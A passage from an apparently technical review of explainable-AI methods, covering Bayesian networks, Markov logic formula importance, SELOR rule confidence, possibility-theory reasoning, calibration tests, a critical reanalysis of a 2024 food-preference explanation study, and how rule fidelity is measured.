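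A table doubles in size with each extra yes/no parent, so the number of parents matters more than the number of variables. For 30 yes/no variables with at most three parents each, 240 entries are enough. But if "like" depends on five clusters, three calorie bands and six rules, its table has 5 × 3 × 2⁶ = 960 rows, and 2,000 recipes provide only about two examples per row. Many of these rows will also be impossible, because the features determine which rules fire. Making both a rule and its conditions parents of the answer adds rows without adding information.

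The decision column should hold the classifier's predictions, because a network learned from the true labels describes people's tastes, and one learned from the rules' predictions describes the rules.

#### Why the arrows are not causes

Data alone often can't determine the direction of the arrows in a Bayesian network, although Contreras and colleagues describe these arrows as causal. With two variables, P(like) × P(cluster 3 | like) and P(cluster 3) × P(like | cluster 3) are the same joint probability, so an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well and gets the same score. With more variables, the data can sometimes determine a direction, under further assumptions. Even then, the arrow describes how features and answers vary together, not how the classifier computes its answer. In Craven's five-input network, where x₄ always equalled x₁ in the data, a search for a Bayesian network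 could draw the arrow to the output from x₄, although the weight on x₄ is zero.

Changing the inputs gives better evidence. PGM-Explainer, an earlier method by Vu and Thai, does this to explain graph neural networks, whose input is a set of linked objects, such as papers that cite one another. It alters the features of randomly chosen objects, records whether the prediction changes, and fits a Bayesian network to those records. Since the method makes the changes itself, a dependence between an object and the prediction is evidence that the classifier responds to that object. However, the altered inputs may be unrealistic, and the arrows between objects in the Bayesian network still don't describe the classifier's internal steps.

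### Markov logic weights

Bayesian networks are awkward for rules about related objects, such as "two reviews by the same person are probably both spam". Markov logic, which Shakya and colleagues used to test embeddings, expresses such rules as weighted formulas. The probability of a state of affairs is proportional to the exponential of the sum of the weights of the formulas that hold in it.

A large weight makes a formula more likely to hold, but the weight isn't a probability, and no fixed formula turns it into one. Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Explanations using Markov Logic* (2019), use three small formulas to show how weights interact. Applied to a restaurant review, they could be:

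- The review is positive AND contains "friendly" (weight 0.5)
- The review is positive AND contains "tasty" (weight 0.6)
- The review contains "friendly" AND "tasty" (weight 0.7)

When the model contains only the "positive and friendly" formula, with a weight of 0.5, there are four possible states. The formula holds in one, which counts e^0.5 = 1.65, and the other three count 1 each, so the formula's probability is 1.65/4.65 = 0.35. Adding the "positive and tasty" formula raises this probability to 0.41, and adding "friendly and tasty" raises it to 0.50, although the weight of "positive and friendly" stays at 0.5.

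If two states differ only in whether a formula with weight w holds, the state in which it holds is e^w times as likely as the other. For instance, if the review is known to contain "friendly" but not "tasty", the probability that it is positive is 1.65/2.65 = 0.62. People often interpret weights this way even when the states also differ in other formulas, which is incorrect.

#### How much a formula matters to one answer

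Ranking formulas by weight would also give the same explanation for every review. In a later paper, Al Farabi, Sarkhel and colleagues, in *Interpretable Explanations for Probabilistic Inference in Markov Logic* (2021), define a formula's importance for a particular answer Q, given the evidence E, as

importance = ∂ log P(Q | E) / ∂w = E[n | Q, E] − E[n | E]

where n is 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it doesn't. Importance is the rate at which the answer's log-probability rises with the formula's weight. It equals the probability that the formula holds when the answer is Q, minus its probability overall. For the answer "positive", the three formulas score as follows:

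| Formula | Weight | Importance, words unknown | Importance, "friendly" present and "tasty" absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and "friendly" | 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.378 |
| Positive and "tasty" | 0.6 | 0.241 | 0 |
| "Friendly" and "tasty" | 0.7 | 0.056 | 0 |

The formula with the largest weight matters least, and the ranking changes with the evidence. Al Farabi and colleagues rank only formulas that contain the answer, so their explanation would omit "friendly and tasty", even though adding that formula raises the probability of "positive" from 0.65 to 0.68.

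The 2019 method instead measures how much each formula adds to the log-odds of the answer, averaged over likely states. Al Farabi and colleagues tested it on Yelp reviews with about 60 people who had studied machine learning. One group rated its explanations and the other rated those of LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. The Markov logic explanations got higher ratings for understanding, trust and usefulness. However, in the spam task LIME was explaining a different classifier that used only words, so the ratings compare the classifiers as well as the explanation methods. The ratings also measure how convincing people found the explanations rather than how correct the explanations were.

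#### Uncertainty in the explanation itself

Exact importance scores take too much computation for large models, so both methods estimate them by Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts with random true/false values and repeatedly redraws one of them given all the others. After enough steps, the share of time it spends in each state approaches that state's probability. This can take very many steps when each object has links to many others, and stopping early makes the scores unreliable and the explanation uncertain, even if the model is perfect.

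The 2021 paper deals with this by sampling from smaller models. It clusters objects by their embeddings, draws some from each cluster, and leaves out any formula nearly equivalent to one already in the smaller model. After repeating this several times, it merges the rankings, giving less weight to models with large importance scores.

Al Farabi and colleagues tested the explanations by predicting each answer from the top-ranked formulas alone. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. SHAP is another tool that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction.

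| Source of the explanation | Restaurant reviews | COVID tweets | Newsgroup articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, similar objects grouped | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Smaller models, formulas drawn at random | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap between the grouped models and the full model is more informative than the comparison with LIME and SHAP, because LIME and SHAP could use only words, while the other methods could also use links between reviews or authors. The weighting probably contributes little to this gap. If one of ten smaller models has importance scores twice as large as the others', it gets a weight of 0.82, and the others get 0.91.

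Over ten runs, the F1 scores of the grouped models had standard deviations of about 0.01. These deviations reflect random variation in the sampling, but all such scores are calculated with the formula weights held fixed. An analyst could relearn the weights on resampled data to see whether the ranking changes.

Both papers explain predictions made by a Markov logic network, not by a neural classifier. Explaining a neural classifier this way would first require fitting a Markov logic network to its predictions, and the importance scores would then describe that network rather than the classifier.

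### Confidence learned together with the rule

Another option is to build the confidence into the classifier. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, introduced SELOR, which rebuilds a neural network so that every answer passes through a rule:

1. Keep the network up to its last hidden layer, and replace the final layer with a generator. The generator picks up to four conditions that are true of the input, such as "contains 'awful'" and "contains 'rude'".
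2. Look at all the training examples that meet these conditions, and calculate a confidence for each class from their labels.
3. Answer with the class that has the highest confidence.

Training adjusts the network and the generator so that the chosen rule gives high confidence to the correct class. The formula for the confidence in class y is

confidence = (n_y + β) / (n + Kβ)

where n examples match the rule, n_y of them have the label y, K is the number of classes, and β is a constant that the program learns. With two classes and β = 1, a rule that matches six examples, all positive, has a confidence of 7/8 = 0.88. If it matches 600, all positive, the confidence is 0.998, and if it matches none, it is 0.5. Rare rules therefore get cautious scores. There are far too many possible rules to count matches for each, so a second neural network estimates the counts after training on 10,000 sampled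 rules of each length.

Lee and colleagues tested SELOR on Yelp reviews, clickbait headlines and census data about income. Its average area under the precision-recall curve was 77.97%, almost the same as the original networks' 77.98%. When the researchers randomly flipped more than 10% of the training labels, SELOR did better than the original networks, presumably because a few wrong labels hardly affect a count over many examples.

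Nine people judged 94% of the explanations reasonable for the reviews and 91% for the income data. The closest competitors scored 90% (LIME) and 61% (RCN, which chooses from a fixed list of rules). Across five training runs on the reviews, the explanations shared 90% of their conditions on average and were identical 71% of the time, so for a sizeable minority of reviews, the stated reason depends partly on the random starting point of training.

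SELOR avoids one weakness of extracted rules because the rule itself determines the answer. But it explains a new model, not one already in use, and the generator is still opaque. If a review contains both "great" and "rude", the rule can show that "rude" led to a negative answer, but not why the generator left out "great".

This also affects the confidence. Suppose 400 training reviews match a rule and 90% of them are positive. The generator might use this rule for only 100 of them and find more specific rules for the other 300. If 80 of the 100 are positive, the stated confidence is about 0.90, but the rule is right only 80% of the time when SELOR uses it. An analyst can fix this by measuring each rule's accuracy on the held-out cases for which the generator chose it, without changing how Lee and colleagues count in training.

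A rule with high confidence can also contain a condition that isn't sensible. One group of rules for positive reviews often included the word "vegas". SELOR lets the user ban such a word without retraining, and sometimes a better one, such as "worth", replaces it. But the ban also made SELOR misclassify a review it had previously got right, one with no clear sign of sentiment. So "vegas" was a real clue in this dataset, though probably a poor one elsewhere.

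### Possibility instead of probability

Some researchers argue that probability is the wrong tool when the uncertainty comes from ignorance, because a probability of 0.5 that a user will "like" a recipe looks the same whether it is based on a thousand similar recipes or on no information. Possibility theory uses two numbers, the possibility Π(A), which measures how compatible A is with what is known, and the necessity N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), which measures how firmly the evidence rules out the opposite of A. Under complete ignorance, "like" and "dislike" both have possibility 1 and necessity 0.

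Baaj and Marquis (2025), in *Π-NeSy*, combine this theory with a neural network. The network recognises simple concepts, such as the digits in a set of images, and rules draw a conclusion from them, such as whether a Sudoku grid is valid. People supply these rules in advance, so Π-NeSy doesn't extract them from the network. Each rule "IF p THEN q" has two parameters between 0 and 1. The rule is certain to degree 1 − r, and its companion, "IF NOT p THEN NOT q", to degree 1 − s. The calculation is:

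Π(q) = max(Π(p), s)

Π(not q) = max(Π(not p), r)

With r = 0.5 and s = 0.3, if condition p definitely holds, q has a possibility of 1 and "not q" has a possibility of 0.5. The necessity of q is therefore 0.5, which doesn't mean a 50% chance. If p definitely fails, q still has a possibility of 0.3.

The network's probabilities must first become possibilities. Baaj and Marquis try two conversions, both of which sort the classes from most to least probable. One gives class i the sum of min(pⱼ, pᵢ) over all classes j. The other adds up pᵢ and the probabilities of all the classes after it. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are:

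| Conversion | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Necessity of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of minimums | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum of the remaining classes | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The same network output thus makes class 1 certain to degree 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the conversion. Summing the remaining classes keeps more information, but it handles ties badly. In an example from Baaj and Marquis, nine digits each have a probability of 0.01, yet their possibilities range from 0.09 down to 0.01 only because of the order they are listed in. The sum of minimums gives tied classes the same possibility. It can also be reversed, so corrections can be passed back from the rules to the network.

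To learn r and s, Π-NeSy solves a system of equations in which minimum and maximum replace addition and multiplication. It discards training examples that fit the rules too poorly. In a worked example with four pairs of images, it discards one pair with an undecided digit and another with a misread digit, then learns from the remaining two that every rule is completely certain. Discarding examples is reasonable when the rules are laws of arithmetic, because the errors come from reading the digits. When the rules are extracted from a classifier, the poor fits may be real exceptions, and discarding them would make the rules look too certain.

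Baaj and Marquis tested the system on adding handwritten numbers and checking Sudoku grids, and they report accuracy that compares well with that of recent similar systems. Minimums and maximums also take much less computation than exact probabilities, but they don't accumulate small uncertainties. Suppose a rule has 81 conditions, one for each digit in a grid, and the network has an independent 0.5% chance of misreading each digit as one particular other digit. The sum of minimums gives each misreading a possibility of 0.01. The possibility that at least one of the 81 is wrong is also 0.01, because the rule takes the maximum, while the actual probability is 33%. Users can therefore rank conclusions by possibility degree, but can't read the degrees as error rates.

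### Testing calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that events given a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. To test this, an analyst applies the rules to new cases, groups the cases by stated probability, and compares each group's average with what happened. Here is an invented example with 400 cases:

| Average stated probability | Cases | Network gave the rule's class | Observed share | 95% interval |
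|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 188 | 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

The rules in the middle group are overconfident, because 0.80 lies outside the interval. In the bottom group, the gap of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases: (200 × 0.01 + 150 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.06) / 400 = 0.05. An analyst can correct the middle group by replacing 0.80 with 0.70, but should then repeat the test on fresh cases.

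A test of a probability has to use the event the probability refers to. The rule from the start of this section has a network agreement of 0.94 and a label agreement of 0.85. Comparing the 0.94 with the true labels would wrongly make it look overconfident by nine percentage points. For a likelihood such as P(cluster 3 | like) = 0.2, the test should check whether about 20% of new recipes that get the answer "like" belong to cluster 3.

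Probabilities should be informative as well as calibrated. A method that gives every recipe a 70% chance of "like" is perfectly calibrated if the network labels 70% of recipes "like", but it doesn't distinguish between recipes. The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², with outcomes coded as 1 and 0, so lower is better. The constant 70% forecast scores 0.21.

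Other common scores can't replace these tests. Moving all of SELOR's confidences halfway towards 0.5 would change every stated probability but leave its precision-recall and F1 scores unchanged. Lee and colleagues compared confidence with human judgement by having three people guess the class from the rule alone. Their agreement with SELOR rose from about 53% at the lowest confidence level to 90% at the highest. This suggests that confident rules make sense to people, but it doesn't show that a confidence of 0.9 means 90% accuracy. The confidence levels also start at 0, so they are presumably not the probability of SELOR's answer, since the more likely of two classes must have a probability of at least 0.5.

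Even a calibrated number covers only some of the uncertainty:

| Method | What the number describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule precision with a Wilson interval | How often the network agrees when the rule fires | Luck in choosing the rule, and new kinds of input |
| Bayesian network | Frequencies in the data used to build it | Doubt about the arrows, and how few examples lie behind a table row |
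| Markov logic importance | How strongly a formula's weight affects one answer | Errors in the learned weights |
| SELOR's confidence | The labels of training examples that match the rule | How the generator chose the rule, and errors in the estimated counts |
| Π-NeSy's degrees | How far the evidence rules out the opposite | How often errors occur, and how small doubts accumulate |

For rules extracted from an existing classifier, the count and the interval ("188 of 200, 0.90 to 0.97") should be reported first, because they take minutes to compute and need no further model. A Bayesian network is worth the extra work if users often lack some feature values or want to ask about combinations of features. In that case, it helps to relearn the network on perhaps 100 resampled versions of the data and report the range of answers. This reveals arrows that change from sample to sample and probability-table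 rows based on few examples.

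## A complete example: explaining a food-preference model

In a 2024 study, Contreras and colleagues applied all the steps so far, from embeddings to probabilities, to one classifier that predicts whether a person will like a recommended recipe. Its inputs are a table of facts about the person, the recipe and the occasion, and the list of ingredients as text. They wanted to know whether rules, embedding analysis and reasoning under uncertainty could together explain a model that uses both kinds of input. They point out that most explanation methods for deep learning handle only one kind of data, and that few account for uncertainty.

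### Simulated users and generated recipes

All the data is synthetic. Contreras and colleagues wrote a simulator that created 500 users and followed each for 730 days. Every user has an age, sex, weight and nutritional goal, and may also have allergies or a diet such as vegan or halal. Some diets are flexible, so a "flexible vegan" prefers vegan food but will eat something else when necessary. Users can move between weight categories over time.

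Each day, a user has a 70% chance of eating breakfast, 90% for lunch, 80% for dinner, and 20% and 40% for two snacks. Counting snacks, users average three meals a day, for a total of about 1.1 million. The simulator also assigns each meal a time, a place and company. For instance, 70% of meals are at home, and users eat half of their meals alone.

Contreras and colleagues generated the 7,000 recipes with OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, querying them in batches to get variety. Each recipe includes ingredients, preparation steps, calories, nutrients, allergens, a price, a taste and cultural factors. The researchers acknowledge that the recipes might not be realistic, but consider this harmless at this stage.

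For each meal, the simulator records a feedback value between 0 (strong dislike) and 1 (strong like). The trained networks predicted like or dislike correctly 97–99% of the time, so the inputs must almost entirely determine the simulated tastes, whereas real tastes are surely less predictable.

The researchers used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with ten-fold cross-validation. They seem to have split the data by meal. If so, nearly every user and recipe in the test set also appears in the training set, because an average recipe occurs in more than 150 meals and an average user eats more than 2,000. The scores would then be weak evidence of how well the model performs on new users or new recipes.

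### From ingredient lists to cluster labels

Contreras and colleagues tried five ways of turning the ingredients into an embedding:

- Word2vec (CBOW) learns word embeddings by predicting a word from its neighbours. The recipe's embedding is the average over its ingredients.
- Word2vec (skip-gram) does the reverse and predicts the neighbours from the word. The averaging is the same.
- Doc2vec extends word2vec to learn one embedding for the whole recipe.
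- Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) is a transformer that embeds whole passages of text.
- BERT is another transformer, used here in the same way.

The first three learned from the recipe collection alone, while USE and BERT came already trained on large amounts of text.

For each embedding, Contreras and colleagues trained a baseline network on the user and recipe data, and a complete network that also received the context (when, where and with whom the user ate). Context raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points with BERT, CBOW and Doc2vec, but by only 0.2 points with skip-gram and USE. They infer that the choice of embedding matters less as a model gets more inputs. Their results don't really support this, because the gap between the best and worst embeddings doubled from 0.8 points to 1.6 when they added context.

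Contreras and colleagues next clustered the embeddings with k-means. For four of the embeddings, the elbow method and the silhouette score indicated between four and six clusters, which they link to the recipes' taste profiles. They describe each cluster by its most probable ingredients. The cluster label replaces the embedding in the rules and the Bayesian network, but the classifier still receives the full embedding.

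They found that cluster membership was strongly related to price, taste and allergens, which makes sense because all three depend on the ingredients. But the clusters may contribute little, since price, taste and allergens are already separate columns in the table and a rule can test them directly. Allergies occur most often in the extracted rules, followed by taste, mealtime, calories and the user's weight. Neither of the two rules printed in the paper contains a cluster condition.

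### One "like" and one "dislike"

DEXiRE, which makes a network's hidden units binary and builds rules from their typical values, extracted the rules from the complete networks. To illustrate them, Contreras and colleagues drew 150 users at random, gave them random recommendations, and printed the rules behind two of the answers:

| Feature | "Like" rule | "Dislike" rule |
|---|---|---|
| User's diet | vegan | vegan |
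| Meal type | recorded | recorded |
| Taste | not sour, not umami | not sour, umami |
| Allergens | not gluten, not wheat | not gluten |
| Fibre | at most 34.4 g | at most 34.4 g |
| Calories | at most 558 | at most 1,033 |
| Protein | at most 14 g | any |
| Carbohydrates | more than 6.9 g | any |
| Fat | more than 1.95 g | any |

Some conditions in the "dislike" rule add little. "Not sour" is redundant if each recipe has one taste, and few single meals contain more than 34.4 grams of fibre or 1,033 calories. Without these conditions, the rule is roughly that a vegan user won't like a gluten-free recipe that tastes of umami.

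In this part of the rule set, taste alone can reverse the answer, because any recipe that satisfies the "like" rule already meets every condition of the "dislike" rule except umami taste. It is less clear why taste has this effect. The condition may be a rough substitute for "not vegan", since umami is typical of meat, fish and aged cheese, but umami is also typical of mushrooms and soy sauce.

The "like" rule doesn't check whether the recipe is vegan. A rice pudding made with milk is sweet and gluten-free, and a portion can easily have 300 calories, 8 grams of protein, 8 grams of fat and 45 grams of carbohydrates. The rule would predict that a vegan likes it. If the simulator seldom pairs vegans with such dishes, the rule could still agree with the network on nearly all the test data. The network might also make the same mistake, and running it on the pudding would quickly show whether it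 does.

### The probability graphs

Contreras and colleagues built a Bayesian network from the rules and the training data, and used it to draw a graph beside each rule. The decision is in the centre, green for "like" and red for "dislike". Around it are three nodes for the user, the context and the recipe, and the feature values of the case are on the outside. The number on each edge is

P(feature has this value | the other evidence, the decision)

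Unlike the rules, the graphs show how the features relate to one another. The graph beside the "like" rule links the recipe's calories, protein, fat and carbohydrates to the user's weight category, nutritional goal and gender, and links the recipe's cluster to its price. The graph beside the "dislike" rule has similar links.

In the "dislike" graph, umami has a likelihood of only about 2%, yet Contreras and colleagues call it a determining factor in the decision. Both can be true because a likelihood doesn't measure how often umami recipes get the answer "dislike".

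Suppose there are 10,000 comparable meals, of which 3,000 get "dislike" and 7,000 get "like". If 60 of the disliked meals (2%) and only three of the liked meals are umami, then 60 of the 63 umami meals get "dislike", or 95%. Umami is rare but nearly always leads to rejection. If 140 of the liked meals were umami instead, 30% of umami meals would get "dislike", the same share as for all 10,000 meals, and umami would make no difference.

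The graph therefore can't show that umami is decisive. Contreras and colleagues use the rules to show that, and they present the case as an example of how the two explanations complement each other. They credit the "like" rule, but the condition "taste = umami" is in the "dislike" rule. That rule shows that umami is decisive for the rule set, but not that it is decisive for the classifier.

Umami accounts for 2% of the "dislike" answers among comparable meals. Other tastes must account for the other 98%, so umami is an unusual reason for rejection, even if it is a sufficient one.

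### Results for the five embeddings

The table shows the results for the complete networks, with standard deviations for the rule sets. Contreras and colleagues define rule length as the number of conditions in each rule, but the two printed rules have only 11 and 7 conditions. The lengths of 41 to 53 in the table therefore presumably refer to whole rule sets, each with about five or six rules of that size.

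| Embedding | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec (CBOW) | 0.990 | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 0.983 ± 0.001 | 50.7 ± 2.9 |
| Word2vec (skip-gram) | 0.977 | 0.978 ± 0.007 | 0.979 ± 0.001 | 41.7 ± 3.7 |
| Doc2vec | 0.989 | 0.873 ± 0.308 | 0.874 ± 0.309 | 46.0 ± 16.4 |
| USE | 0.976 | 0.976 ± 0.007 | 0.980 ± 0.001 | 40.9 ± 4.1 |
| BERT | 0.992 | 0.985 ± 0.001 | 0.984 ± 0.001 | 52.7 ± 3.7 |

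Apart from Doc2vec, the rule sets agree with their networks on about 98% of cases, which is high for so few rules, though how impressive this is also depends on how common the answer "like" is. The more accurate networks have longer rule sets. The CBOW and BERT networks are right at least 99% of the time and their rule sets have over 50 conditions, while the skip-gram and USE networks are right about 98% of the time and their rule sets have about 41. The better networks may have learned extra regularities, perhaps about context, that take more conditions to describe.

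### What went wrong with Doc2vec

Contreras and colleagues think DEXiRE produced degraded rules with biased predictions because it found distinctive patterns in the hidden layers but not in the Doc2vec embeddings. Neither the elbow method nor the silhouette score gave a definite number of clusters, so they conclude that the embeddings are spread almost uniformly.

The standard deviation suggests instead that nearly all the runs went well and one failed almost completely. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.874, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.33, or 0.35 with the n − 1 formula for ten runs. The reported value is 0.309, close to that maximum. Moderately worse rules in every run would give a much smaller spread, and two complete failures in ten would have pulled the average down to 0.80 or less.

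Suppose one run produced an empty rule set, which gives no answers and scores zero on everything, and the rest all had the same score x. With n runs, the average is (n − 1)x/n. The standard deviation is x/√n if the formula divides by n − 1, or x√(n − 1)/n if it divides by n. The table compares the reported results with two versions of this scenario, the first using n − 1 and the second using n:

| Measure | Reported | One failure in ten runs | One failure in nine runs |
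|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.874 ± 0.309 | others 0.971, spread 0.307 | others 0.983, spread 0.309 |
| Recall | 0.889 ± 0.314 | others 0.988, spread 0.312 | others 1.000, spread 0.314 |
| Conditions | 46.0 ± 16.4 | others 51.1, spread 16.2 | others 51.8, spread 16.3 |

Ten runs fit almost exactly, and the study used ten folds. Nine runs fit even better, but it isn't clear why one fold would be missing. Ordinary variation of about three conditions between the successful runs would explain the small remaining difference in length.

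This is an inference from the published averages, and only the scores of the individual runs could confirm it. But it explains why every measure, including the number of conditions, fell in the same proportion. A rule set that always answered "dislike" would also have had zero recall, but its accuracy would have been well above zero because some of its answers would be right. Contreras and colleagues list empty rules among the possible failures of rule extraction.

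If the inference is correct, the successful Doc2vec runs had a fidelity of 0.97 to 0.98 and about 51 conditions. These results are similar to those for CBOW and BERT, whose networks were about as accurate as Doc2vec's. The lack of clusters can't have done much harm in those runs. Contreras and colleagues computed the embeddings before splitting the data, so every run had the same recipe embeddings, whether or not they formed clusters.

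The missing clusters might still have made an empty rule set more likely, but one failure is too little evidence to tell, since a random failure would have a one in five chance of affecting Doc2vec. DEXiRE's pruning could also be the cause, because it discards conditions with low coverage and may occasionally discard all of them. Anyone who gets a result like this should look at each run separately before changing the embedding. A default answer for inputs on which no rule fires would prevent a score of zero.

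An embedding without clear clusters can still be informative. For example, recipes might vary gradually from light to rich, which a classifier can use even though there are no separate clusters for k-means to find. The Doc2vec network was 98.9% accurate, but we don't know how much the ingredients contributed to that accuracy because Contreras and colleagues didn't train a network without them.

### What the study left untested

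The most useful missing experiment would remove each part in turn. Training the classifier without ingredients would show whether the text matters, and extracting the rules without cluster labels would show whether the clusters improve the rules. If fidelity stayed at 0.98 without the labels, the study would show that DEXiRE works on tabular data but would barely test embedding analysis. This outcome is quite plausible because the other Doc2vec runs had near-normal scores.

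Contreras and colleagues planned to score the Bayesian network's predictions with the same measures as the rules, but their results tables cover only the classifiers and the rule sets. They give no figures to support their conclusion that rules and probabilities together improve overall performance. They also didn't test whether the probabilities are calibrated.

They also did not change an input and rerun the classifier. For the rejected recipe, this would mean replacing "umami" with another taste, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the answer became "like". Doing this for a few hundred meals would test whether umami is decisive much more directly than either the rule or the graph. They did compare the most common features in the rules with the simulator's settings and report a close match. This also checks the rules, but less directly.

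No real users took part, so it is unknown whether people understand a rule with 11 conditions or a graph full of likelihoods. Part of the group tested a separate nutrition chatbot with people, and *Explainable EREBOTS* (2024) reports that most participants appreciated its recommendations and explanations. But the chatbot's explanations are sentences in a conversation, so the result doesn't carry over to these rules and graphs.

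Contreras and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their simulator leaves out stress, political views, personal preferences and psychological states. A Bayesian network that learns its own arrows may produce a structure that makes no sense for food, and they think only experts in the field can identify the real causes. Rule sets can also be contradictory, biased or so specific that they cover few cases.

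### Combining the explainers by vote

As a remedy, they propose using the cluster labels, the rule set and the Bayesian network together, so that if one fails on a case, the others can still supply an approximate explanation. They suggest three ways to settle disagreements: taking a majority vote, using the first explainer that produces an answer, or using the explainer that performs best. They didn't test any of these.

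Taking the first available answer would help when the rule set is empty, because the Bayesian network could still provide one. The case for a majority vote is weaker. If three explainers each match the classifier on 90% of cases and err independently, a majority matches it on 97.2%. But the Bayesian network here learns from the rules and from the same training data, and it uses the same clusters as the rules, so their errors probably overlap. If all three explainers always err together, the majority still matches the classifier on only 90% of cases.

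A vote can even be less accurate than the best explainer alone when the others are much weaker. Suppose the rules match the classifier on 98% of cases and the other two explainers on 85% each, again with independent errors. The majority then matches it on only 97.2%, because the two weaker explainers sometimes outvote the rules when the rules are right.

A vote also combines only the predictions, not the reasons for them. The rules might predict "dislike" because of umami and the Bayesian network because of calories, and the vote would count this as agreement. It would be better to show the user that the reasons differ than to report only the majority prediction.

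### Later work

The group seems not to have published a second study of the full pipeline. HES-SO Valais-Wallis' list of the first author's publications, *Publikationen von Victor H. Contreras*, still begins with the 2024 paper. The software is available, though. *Libraries and Datasets*, the software page of the explainable AI research project Expectation, includes Pro-DEXiRE, a Python library that adds probabilistic reasoning to DEXiRE's rules.

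Calvaresi, one of the recipe study's three researchers, also worked on DEXiRE-EVO, the evolutionary method for explaining bankruptcy predictions. That 2026 study used data from real Italian firms instead of simulated data, but it continued only the rule extraction, without text embeddings, clusters or a Bayesian network.

Fabbretti and colleagues improved on the method in two ways. They kept all of a firm's records in the same part of the data, so no firm in the test set had appeared in training. They also retrained the classifier without its economic and sector-level inputs, such as inflation and regional growth. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.901 to 0.879, while the rules' fidelity hardly changed (0.854 with those inputs and 0.859 without them). Retraining the recipe classifier without the ingredient embeddings would similarly show how much the text contributes.

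## Measuring how often the rules agree with the network

Four of the five rule sets in the food study agreed with their networks on about 98% of cases. Whether that is a good result depends on how the researchers counted agreement, and on how well a trivial rule set would have done. The usual formula is

fidelity = (1/n) Σᵢ [R(xᵢ) = N(xᵢ)]

where R(xᵢ) is the rule set's class for input xᵢ, N(xᵢ) is the network's class, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The true labels don't appear in it.

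Some papers use "fidelity" to mean something other than agreement between the rules and the network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the word often refers to agreement with the training data. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for how well an explanation matches the model's internal mechanisms, which is closer to faithfulness. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is an average loss, so lower values are better.

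### What the formula leaves open

Fidelity is an average over a chosen collection of inputs, so the same rules can score very differently on another collection. For example, the rules for Craven's five-input network that test x₄ in place of x₁ have a fidelity of 1.00 on data in which x₁ and x₄ are always equal. Over all 32 possible inputs, their fidelity is 0.75, because they disagree with the network on eight. If a network has only a few yes/no inputs, it is best to check every combination. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) illustrates its extraction method on a network with two such inputs, where four checks cover every combination. For larger networks, the sample should resemble the inputs that the explanation is for.

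Comparing classes also discards information. If the network gives "like" a probability of 0.51, a surrogate that gives 0.49 counts as wrong and one that gives 0.99 counts as right. Comparing scores is more informative, but it isn't possible for plain IF-THEN rules, which output only a class. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 prediction models and wrote surrogates for them. The surrogates' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), differed from the models' by 0.126 on average, equivalent to a change in probability from 0.50 to 0.53. For neural networks the average difference was 0.269, equivalent to a change from 0.50 to 0.57.

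Fidelity can change greatly depending on how inputs that match no rule are counted. *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) compared six extraction methods on eight datasets, with 100 runs each. REFNE, an older method, allows at most three conditions per rule, and its rules covered only 35.3% of inputs on the page_blocks dataset. Counting uncovered inputs as disagreements, its fidelity was 0.343 over all inputs, but 0.343/0.353, or about 0.97, on the inputs its rules covered. If uncovered inputs were given a default class, and the network assigned 90% of them to that class, fidelity over all inputs would be about 0.93. The 0.343 figure is the right one for someone who needs an explanation for every decision, and 0.97 is acceptable only if the coverage is reported with it.

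Rules for different classes can fire on the same input. ECLAIRE then takes a majority vote, while NeuroRule adds up the coefficients of the rules that fire for each class. If two "like" rules with coefficients of 0.4 each and one "dislike" rule with a coefficient of 0.9 all fire, the vote gives "like", but the sum gives "dislike" because 0.9 is more than 0.8. A published rule set is therefore incomplete without its procedure for combining rules.

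Finally, fidelity should be measured on inputs that weren't used to fit the rules. Kopanja and colleagues fitted their surrogates to the test data and measured fidelity on the same data. An ordinary decision tree scored 1.0 on all eight datasets, with up to 175 rules. A tree with no size limit will reproduce almost any answers it was fitted to, so this score doesn't show how well the rules would match the network on new inputs. Ideally, the inputs weren't used to train the network either, because networks tend to be more confident on their training examples.

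### A constant rule as the baseline

A rule set that always gives the network's most common answer needs no extraction, so its fidelity is the natural baseline. Contreras and colleagues don't report how often their networks answered "like", but their other figures are enough to calculate it.

The network with Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) embeddings had an accuracy of 0.976. For the class "like", its recall was 1.000, and 96.6% of its "like" answers were correct. Since it found every liked recipe, all its errors must be disliked recipes that it labelled "like". Those errors make up 2.4% of all cases and 3.4% of the "like" answers, so about 71% of its answers were "like" (0.024/0.034).

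Because the published figures are rounded to three decimals, the true share could be anywhere from 68% to 73%. The simulator's settings provide a rough check. The simulator draws each user's feedback from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and 69% of such values lie above 0.5. If 0.5 is the cut-off for "like", this is close to the 68% of truly liked recipes that the calculation implies.

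The one-line rule "always like" would therefore reach a fidelity of about 0.71. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

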